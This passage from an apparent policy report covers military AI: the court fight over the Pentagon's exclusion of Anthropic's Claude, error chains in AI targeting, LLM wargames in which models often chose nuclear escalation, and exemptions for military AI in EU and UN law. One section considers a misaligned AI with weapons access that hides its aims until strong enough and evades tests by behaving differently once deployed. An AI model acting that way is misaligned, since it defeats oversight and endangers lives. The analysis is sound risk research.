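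In the Washington ruling, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't access the model afterwards. The ruling thus treats the refusals that protect the public from a terrorist as a national security risk when the customer is the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. This gives any company that wants military contracts a reason to build in fewer restrictions.

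Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether this reasoning would also make a logistics company a supply chain risk if it refused to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. The law firm also finds it hard to reconcile the two courts' accounts of the government's motive. Judge Lin thought the government was retaliating for criticism, but the Washington majority saw only a failed negotiation over a contract term.

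The government's arguments about Claude's opacity also apply to the models that replace it. According to Fortune (2026), government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, in the other court, called Claude "a fundamental black box". But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models of this kind. If nobody can predict how these models will behave, that is a reason to be careful about giving any of them control of a weapon, which was roughly Anthropic's position.

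### Where things stood in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

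With both rulings in force, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts under the 2018 law, but Judge Lin's injunction still blocked the other designation and related measures. The Pentagon had set a 30 September deadline to end its work with Anthropic. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to do. His statement does not rule out other uses.

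In the same interview, which Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes at length, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These limits are much broader than the two in the court record. He may have been thinking of the company's earlier terms, or he may read the ban on autonomous warfare very broadly. Either way, someone who heard only the interview would misunderstand what Anthropic had insisted on.

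### Cyber skills serve everyone

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were starting to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is particularly good at finding software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a programme to use it for cyber defence. Judge Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it around that time. Michael himself treated Mythos as a separate national security matter because it could find and repair such flaws.

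By 1 December, Anthropic was offering a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, to American public-sector security teams through a government cloud service. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some of the organisations in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. One of them, the contractor Booz Allen, said a single analyst had used an earlier version to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

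The total is hard to interpret because the organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been repaired. Anthropic expects checking and repair to become the bottleneck, because people who know the systems still have to approve each fix. If each repair took a programmer half a day (an invented figure), 129,000 repairs would take one person about 290 years. Until a flaw is repaired, it is useful to any attacker who learns of it.

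Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it, steal from a hospital or spy on a foreign ministry. Anthropic therefore controls who can use Mythos by vetting organisations through its Cyber Verification Program. This should keep out most criminals, but it does less to prevent attacks by states, because a public agency can pass the vetting as a defender while working alongside people who break into networks. The usage policy that Anthropic offered the Pentagon for Claude allowed offensive cyber operations, so the company evidently didn't regard all state attacks as misuse.

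A state's attack tools can also end up with other attackers. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked computers around the world for ransom and disrupted patient care at hospitals in Britain. It spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly kept secret for its own use until someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it. The American and British governments blamed the attack on North Korea.

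### How far downstream defences reach

WannaCry also offers some support for Narayanan and Kapoor. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, and computers that had installed it were safe from this method of spreading. The patch worked equally well against criminals, North Korea and the NSA, whether or not the attack was lawful. But someone had to tell Microsoft about the flaw first, and a government that wants to exploit a flaw has a reason not to report it.

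Other harms give downstream defences less to work with when the user is a state:

| Harm | Defence against a criminal | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Software makers repair flaws | Works if the repair comes in time |
| Biological attack | Suppliers screen orders for dangerous materials | Weak, because a state can make its own |
| Mass surveillance | Police and courts enforce privacy law | Depends on courts and legislators restraining their own government |
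| Killing with targeting software | Police and weapons laws | Depends mostly on the attacking army's own rules |

The Soviet Union shows why screening is weak against states. It ran a large biological weapons programme for years after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. It had its own laboratories and factories, so no supplier could have stopped the programme by refusing an order. But a state with that much expertise has less need of a chatbot, so the developer's refusals might not matter much either.

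Surveillance is a less clear case. Americans can sue their government, and Congress can change the law on buying data from brokers. These are downstream defences in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and they may work better than a clause in a company's contract. But they are slow, and people can use them only if they find out what the government is doing. People in other countries usually can't use these defences, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance didn't cover them either.

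In targeting, the defences closest to the harm are the attacking army's own lawyers, reviewers and rules on how sure an officer must be. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is still literally true here, since an officer can sometimes determine whether the person in a file is a combatant and a model can't. But the same army uses the software, judges whether the use was proper and decides what to publish. A supplier that dislikes the result can stop selling, but the army can buy from a competitor.

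## Accidents, escalation and loss of control in military systems

Armed forces can also cause disasters with AI unintentionally. A system might send a missile to the wrong target. Machines that act too fast or give bad advice might turn a crisis into a war. A misaligned system might already have access to weapons when it starts to act against its owners' intentions.

### How a wrong answer becomes a wrong strike

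An army that uses AI for targeting may run several programs in sequence. One transcribes an intercepted phone call, and others translate it, link the speaker to a building and estimate how many civilians are inside. An officer then approves or rejects the strike. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) warns that errors accumulate along such a chain because each program works from the output of the one before.

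Suppose four programs are each right 95 per cent of the time and make their errors independently. All four are right in 81 per cent of cases. If the officer reviewing the files spots nine out of ten faulty ones, about 2 per cent of the approved strikes rest on an error. If the officer has come to trust the software and spots only half, the share rises to about 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much the error rate depends on the officer's check.

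Some errors are invisible to the officer using the system. Khlaaf and West cite an Israeli program that estimated the number of civilians near a target from phones connected to nearby cell towers. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who didn't have one. An officer who saw only the total couldn't tell that it left out these children. If the army later uses the same kind of data to assess the strike, it will miss them again.

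### How engineers decide what risk to tolerate

Under MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, engineers list what could go wrong with a system and rate each hazard by severity and probability. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the rest. A hazard that could kill even one person belongs in the worst severity category. The more risk remains, the more senior the official who has to accept it before anyone uses the system.

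The standard also covers software, and it requires the most rigorous testing for programs that control dangerous hardware when no human can step in. Programs that only inform a human decision need less. A targeting assistant could therefore be tested less rigorously than the guidance system of the missile it helps to aim, even though a mistake in either can destroy the wrong house.

Safety engineers often express tolerable risk as a "safety integrity level", which Khlaaf and West give as an example of a clear threshold. A safety device at the lowest level may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level at most once in 10,000. The levels are meant for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, so they don't directly apply to a program that suggests targets. But Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to spot stale information before the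 Minab school strike. If so, they were using it as a safety device, and nobody has published evidence that it met even the lowest level in that role.

To be 95 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. For the lowest level, about 30 trials would be enough. To complete 30,000 trials within the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models, testers would have to run 1,000 a day.

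### Does talk of a race lower the bar?

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision of how much risk to accept, which belongs to the public. Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, close to the risks of ordinary life. He did this work during the nuclear arms race, so competition with a dangerous rival doesn't rule out strict limits.

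No government has set a comparable limit for AI. According to Khlaaf and West, the companies have instead adopted familiar safety terms without keeping their meaning. A "safety case", for example, used to be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting, much as aviation regulators certify a specific design of aircraft rather than vehicles in general. Some AI companies now use the term for claims such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or naming a use.

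They argue that talk of a race with China makes this worse because it presents testing as a delay the country can't accept. The armed forces could then end up relying on systems that an enemy can easily fool or sabotage, the opposite of what the race is meant to achieve.

Khlaaf and West's best institutional example is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI models for defence. When it ended, the Pentagon created a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This shows a change of priorities, but Khlaaf and West don't identify any weapons programme that accepted a higher risk of accidents because of China. Hegseth's memo of January 2026, which appeared after their paper, is stronger evidence. It put speed first, and its Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, because the standard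 isn't a statute.

The paper is less convincing when it blames fears of existential risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who are among the people most worried about such risks, built the model that shows how racing makes disaster more likely. A government that fears AI could just as well slow down. It lowers its standards because it believes a rival won't slow down.

Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as the threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Human performance is a reasonable benchmark for a single decision, but a limit on total harm also has to account for how many decisions the software makes possible. Suppose officers misidentify one target in ten and software misidentifies one in twenty. If the army uses the software to attack 1,000 targets instead of 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 50, even though the error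 rate has halved.

Military standards can also affect civilian safety by setting precedents for civilian standards. If armed forces get used to software that often fails, power companies and police forces may accept it more readily. An analyst who left out military uses would miss this effect, even if their only aim was to protect civilians at home.

### Why accidents alone are unlikely to kill millions

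Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, ask whether military AI could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world within a few years. They think autonomous weapons are unlikely to do so by themselves in the near future.

Cost isn't the main obstacle to a mass attack with small killer drones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimates that they could cost $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the price, an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $40 million. At the same rate, killing a million people would take two million drones and cost $400 million.

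Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain so many drones. They relied partly on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 military attack drones in ten years. That forecast has proved far too low, since Russia and Ukraine now build millions of small attack drones. Most of these still need a pilot, though, and a state that wanted to kill a million people already has other weapons that could do it. Such an attack would also be deliberate. A single faulty drone, or even a faulty targeting system, would have to set off something larger to cause a catastrophe on this scale.

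Nuclear war is the obvious way military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people. By another estimate, smoke from 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, putting up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Scientists still dispute the climate models behind that figure.

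### Six routes to nuclear war

Nuclear escalation can be intentional, as when a state thinks it can win by striking first. It can be inadvertent, when leaders act on false information, or accidental, when people and machines fail together and weapons go off without a proper decision. A third party can also provoke two rivals into fighting each other. Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could lead to one or more of these.

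| Route | How it could lead to nuclear use |
|---|---|
| AI takes part in launch decisions | Software authorises a launch or draws up a target list, and no human questions a false alarm |
| Leaders have less time | Fast fighting, or just the belief that the enemy's AI is fast, leads to a rushed decision |
| AI fails in a supporting system | A fault in a power grid, an intelligence system or a transport vehicle spreads to the nuclear forces |
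| AI corrupts information | Disinformation misleads leaders, or helps a third party to provoke them |
| AI strengthens cyberattacks | Attackers disrupt nuclear command, or a state mistakes an attack on ordinary forces for one |
| AI upsets the balance of forces | Drones that track submarines make a first strike look possible, or rivals rush unsafe systems into service |

The first route has a precedent in Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. It could launch the country's nuclear arsenal semi-automatically if sensors detected an attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost, though a few human operators remained part of it. Maas and colleagues see little interest in full automation today, and all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

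Even if all nine nuclear-armed states kept such a promise, it would cover only the use of AI in launch decisions. A president with sole authority to launch could still have only six minutes to decide, with a false report and an adviser who relies on a chatbot.

Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, well before anyone considers using nuclear weapons. If two navies sent autonomous drones to the same stretch of sea, one drone might misclassify a manoeuvre as an attack and fire. Other drones could return fire within seconds, and the battle could be over before either government learned of it. Both governments might then put their forces on alert, and each side's warning software might flag the other's alert as preparation for war. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody has the authority to halt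 two rival navies. Their governments would have to agree on a way to pause in advance or improvise one during the crisis.

Maas and colleagues don't estimate how likely any route is, and a list of possible routes can make a danger look larger than it is. Some routes also start in civilian systems. A power company's software or a generator of fake videos, for example, could contribute to a nuclear crisis. A study that covered only civilian or only military uses would not fully capture these interactions.

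### Language models in simulated crises

If military staff use language models for advice, the answers could make escalation more or less likely. Researchers have tested this by putting models in charge of imaginary countries.

Rivera and colleagues published one of the first such experiments in 2024, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Models played invented nations, and most of them escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and changed with the scenario. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

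Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

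Payne reports that 95 per cent of games reached the level of tactical nuclear use and 76 per cent reached threats against the enemy's homeland or worse. After a nuclear-level move, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time. In roughly 650 moves, none of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Most strikingly, GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit but became far more aggressive when the scenario set a deadline. It lost all of its matches against other models without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. In one game it chose a set of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A random accident, which the rules allowed for, then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war, and the rival could see only the result.

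### How much the rules decide

Several of these results depend on the rules of the game. Whoever chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A player who conceded therefore lost territory immediately, while the benefits that real leaders might hope for, such as survival, counted for little. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned this.

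The accidents were also built into the games. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating beyond the level the model selected. At 10 per cent, a game with ten such actions would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident, so it is unsurprising that 86 per cent of the games had one. That figure depends on the assumed accident rate, and nobody knows whether accidents would be that common.

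The count of nuclear use may also be too high, because threatening all-out nuclear war ranks above using a small nuclear weapon on the battlefield on Payne's ladder. A model that only made the threat would apparently still count as having passed the level of tactical nuclear use. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other parts of the scenario, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios.

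Two later experiments used designs different from his games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models one-off decisions. Each of their 76 escalation scenarios had real countries as the decision-makers and offered five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order. Together with questions on other topics, such as arms control, this produced about 380,000 answers.

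No model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

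The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a much starker choice. They advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Launching always won the game, and the instructions didn't mention civilians. When the country was already winning and didn't need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of runs in English, but never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its thinking in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

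GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, and its behaviour ranged from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them:

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A limited time to avoid defeat | Every game |
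| Touchent | The last move against a defenceless rival | 93–100% of runs |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because a long game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even so, the differences are too large for anyone to describe GPT-5.2 simply as cautious or aggressive.

### What the games show about governments

The experiments are weak evidence of how governments would behave, because a language model has no cities to lose and no generals, allies or voters to answer to. No model in Payne's games made the kind of concession that both superpowers made in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

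Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also considers that leaders since 1945 may have been lucky and that the taboo on nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks. His games can't establish either explanation, since the models could have refused concessions simply because the rules made conceding disadvantageous.

The experiments are more useful as tests of the models. They show that a deadline, the choice of country or the language of the reasoning can change a recommendation a great deal. A model that recommends restraint in a calm test may not do so in a crisis, so a defence ministry that buys one should test it under time pressure and in the languages its staff use, and ask each question more than once.

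It is unclear whether the advice would change what leaders do. A good adviser might ignore a reckless suggestion, or the suggestion might make a nuclear threat seem like a normal option. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models', and they call for studies of people and models working together. A useful study would give officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

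### When a misaligned system already has weapons

A misaligned system can give bad advice, but it becomes more dangerous if it can act, which is a reason to worry about giving it access to weapons. Maas and colleagues write that risks from much more capable AI could be especially significant in a military context, though they set the subject aside to focus on nearer-term dangers.

The imagined planning system learned to accept weaker evidence for its targets. If an insurance company used similar software to find fraud, the same fault would produce false accusations, but people could complain and the company could correct its mistakes. In a military headquarters, the fault could kill people before anyone noticed it. If the system could also order strikes, they could happen without a person acting on its advice.

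An AI system deployed in an office that set out to harm people would first have to get money, helpers or access to dangerous equipment, and each attempt might fail or expose it. If the system were deployed in a military network, its owners might already have given it what it needed.

The reply is that a sufficiently capable system wouldn't need existing weapons. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined one that hides its aims until it is strong enough to build its own weapons. It might also persuade people to work for it, or break into the arsenal of whichever country guarded its weapons worst. Keeping such a system out of one army's network would then achieve very little.

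A simple formula shows where the two sides disagree. Let a be the probability that a system is dangerously misaligned, g the probability that it can get the means to kill, and s the probability that nobody stops it in time:

probability of lethal harm = a × g × s

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 1 per cent and s is 50 per cent. For an office system with a 0.1 per cent chance of getting hold of a weapon (g), the result is 5 in a million. Giving that system a weapon raises g to 1 and the result to 5,000 in a million, a thousand times as much. For a system capable enough that g is already 90 per cent, giving it a weapon raises the result only from 4,500 to 5,000 in a million. The example shows that weapons access matters most for systems that are capable enough to do harm with a weapon but not capable enough to get one.

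Military use can also change s, in either direction. Unlike most offices, armed forces have guards, isolated networks and, for nuclear weapons, rules that require two people to act together. But engineers design many weapons to keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, and the order to stop may travel over the same link. Developers may be unable to help either. Anthropic, for example, couldn't alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon was running it.

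Khlaaf and West would probably object to the whole exercise, because they regard claims about what AI might one day do on its own as too vague for engineers to verify. Nobody can measure a future system, so this is a fair criticism of any precise estimate. But their own methods also have trouble here, because a test shows how often a system fails only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* team that tests often miss misalignment. Even 30,000 successful trials would prove little about a system that acted differently once it had real weapons.

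### What this means for separate treatment

Anyone who thinks access to weapons matters has good reason to treat military uses of AI separately. A model in a command network would need stricter rules than the same model in an office, such as a ban on ordering strikes and a physical switch that only a person can operate. But an assessment that left out military uses would miss the settings where an ordinary fault is most likely to kill people.

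The distinction between military and civilian systems matters less to someone who expects AI to become capable enough to get its own weapons. On that view, the priority is to make such a system safe before anyone runs it, or not to build it, whether its owner is an army or a software company. Rules on weapons access could even do harm if they convinced a government that the problem was solved. Military rivalry would still matter, but mainly because it might lead someone to build the system too soon.

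Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI, apart from their later statement on nuclear weapons, but this exclusion fits poorly with their gradual view of progress. On that view, g should stay low for a long time, which is when giving a system weapons makes the most difference. The AI Futures Project forecasts much faster progress, so it could more easily have justified leaving weapons access out of its analysis of misalignment, at least for the period after superintelligence arrives.

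## Laws and international bodies that exempt military AI

Since 2024 the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations have each written rules for AI or set up bodies to study it, and all three have excluded military uses. Governments discuss military AI in separate talks, which had not produced a binding treaty by December 2026.

### What the three exemptions cover

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. Under Article 2(3), it doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this clause, as the current text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* shows.

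The legislators explained the military exemption in *Recital 24*, part of the preamble to the EU AI Act. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Defence policy, including the use of lethal force, comes under public international law, which the legislators considered a more appropriate framework for regulating military AI.

While the Act was still a draft, critics complained that the boundary of the exemption was vague. ECNL (2022), a group that defends civil society organisations, asked whether the exemption would cover systems that companies develop on their own initiative to sell to armies, and whether it would extend to peacekeeping. The final text does exempt the companies' systems. Whether it exempts peacekeeping is less clear, because Recital 24 lists humanitarian work among the uses that bring a military system back under the Act, and peacekeepers do both military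 and humanitarian work.

The AI Act's exemption for national security may be open to challenge. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption contradicts earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In a 2020 case about intelligence agencies and phone data, the court held that a government can't escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exemption for intelligence agencies, though the case gives less support for applying the Act to armies.

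The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention doesn't cover national defence because the organisation's Statute excludes defence from its work, as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU join. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) likewise limits its purpose to the organisation's mandate.

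The convention treats national security more strictly than defence. Governments don't have to apply it to national security activities, but they must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) nevertheless calls this a blanket exemption, because it covers companies as well as public agencies. The dispute has had no practical effect so far, because the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force and, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), only the EU had ratified it by September 2026.

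The UN exemption covers research and discussion rather than rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI every year, and an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss it. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain" and gives no reason.

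Negotiators tightened this limit during drafting. A UN (2025) draft from June said only that an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact, dealt with non-military matters. By July, another UN (2025) draft applied the limit to the panel and the dialogue themselves. The drafts don't show who asked for the change. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote.

### One model, three users

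Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model in Europe that can describe what is in a picture. Under the AI Act, the company has to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If the model is among the most powerful, the company also has to test it for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Customers who build the model into a product that the Act treats as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, have further duties.

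A defence ministry then buys the model and adapts it to recognise people in drone footage. The Act doesn't apply to this use. According to Recital 24, the exemption covers civilian products later used for military purposes, with or without modification. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a contractor who runs the system for the ministry is also exempt, because the exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it. The ministry still has to follow national law, human rights law and, in an armed conflict, the law of war.

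The company's duties continue for the model it sells to civilians. They might even continue for a model it sold only to the ministry, because the military exemption mentions AI systems but not AI models, whereas the scientific research exemption mentions both. Only the Court of Justice could settle this.

Finally, the ministry lends its adapted system to the police, who want to find an armed robber in live footage from a city's cameras. The Act applies again, even if the loan is temporary. As the new user, the police must check that the system complies before they use it. The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent certain threats such as terrorist attacks, or find people suspected of specified serious crimes. The police would need a national law that allows the search and, normally, permission beforehand from a judge or an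 independent authority.

If the police searched recorded footage instead, the Act would classify the use as high-risk but not ban it. The Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for such systems, but the EU has postponed most of these requirements until December 2027. This was partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In December 2026, the Act would therefore strictly limit police use of live footage but impose few duties on their use of recordings, though data protection law covers both.

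The police may also take on a manufacturer's duties. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and must show that the system meets the requirements. That would be difficult for a police force that didn't build the software and can't see the ministry's classified training data. If a company had instead offered the adapted system to both armies and police from the start, making it comply would have been the company's responsibility.

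The European Commission's guidelines give live face recognition for an intelligence agency as an example of a use exempt from the EU's AI Act, even if a private operator carries it out. Police work to prevent threats to the public stays under the Act, but preventing terrorism can count as either police work or national security, which is exempt. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act*, human rights groups fear that police will use the exemption to get around the Act's bans. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, but its guidelines aren't binding.

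### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after more than a decade of discussions, a group of government experts settled on elements for an agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). They did not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

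A review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026), resistance came mainly from Russia, the United States and Israel. The convention works by consensus, so any of them could have blocked an agreement.

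The talks ended on 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible.

Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blamed years of deadlock on states that abused the consensus rule. Some observers and former officers now want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Governments agreed the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty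 on autonomous weapons could likewise set strong rules that don't bind the largest armies.

The treaty talks concern autonomous weapons, so even a strong treaty would leave out much of the military AI in use today. Systems such as Lavender and Maven only propose targets to an officer.

### Broader talks and national policy

The General Assembly has discussed military AI more broadly, affirming in resolution 79/239 of December 2024 that international law, including the law of war and human rights law, applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees supported a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. That is many more than the about 100 states that pressed for binding rules in Geneva, perhaps because General Assembly resolutions aren't binding.

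The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also cover more than weapons, including decision-support systems. They produce political declarations that countries can choose whether to endorse. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. Israel took part but didn't sign, and the organisers hadn't invited Russia. China declined to endorse the document from the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China declined.

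Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, allows them but requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires testing, training and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) criticises the directive for leaving key terms open. For example, the Pentagon has to review a weapon again after a "substantial" update to its AI model, but the directive doesn't define "substantial". This matters more if suppliers release new models every few months.

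The directive is also easier to change than a law. Like the Pentagon's system safety standard, it isn't a statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive parts of it.

The newest talks are between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel could help if two navies' drones fired on each other by mistake, but only if both governments were willing to use it for military incidents.

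### A definition based on AI

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the talks have defined the problem badly. The US definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the usual one and doesn't mention AI. It therefore includes old weapons with simple, predictable software, and some critics say it could include naval mines. Other definitions are too narrow. One influential proposal would cover only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which excludes nearly every weapon in use.

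Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead propose extra oversight for systems that meet two criteria. The system must rely on machine learning to function, and that reliance must create risks particular to AI, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain or getting worse after deployment. It must also contribute with some autonomy to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a human.

The two definitions give different results for several systems:

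| System | US definition | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy, an Israeli munition from the 1980s that homes in on radar | Covered | Not covered |
| Lavender | Not covered | Covered |
| The Zaporizhzhia drone, if the Ukrainian account is right | Covered | Covered |
| A chatbot that drafts memos for officers | Not covered | Not covered |

The proposal's main strength is that it covers Lavender, which both the AI Act and the autonomous weapons talks leave out. But the paper calls such systems "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", which is confusing when a human makes the final decision. A government could use that confusion to reject the definition.

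It would also be hard to apply from outside. An inspector can see whether a drone has an antenna, but not whether its software needs machine learning. The paper's list of examples includes the Geran-2, Russia's version of an Iranian drone, whose early models only flew to preset coordinates. Later versions may well qualify, but an inspector would have to open one up to find out.

### Harm to civilian research

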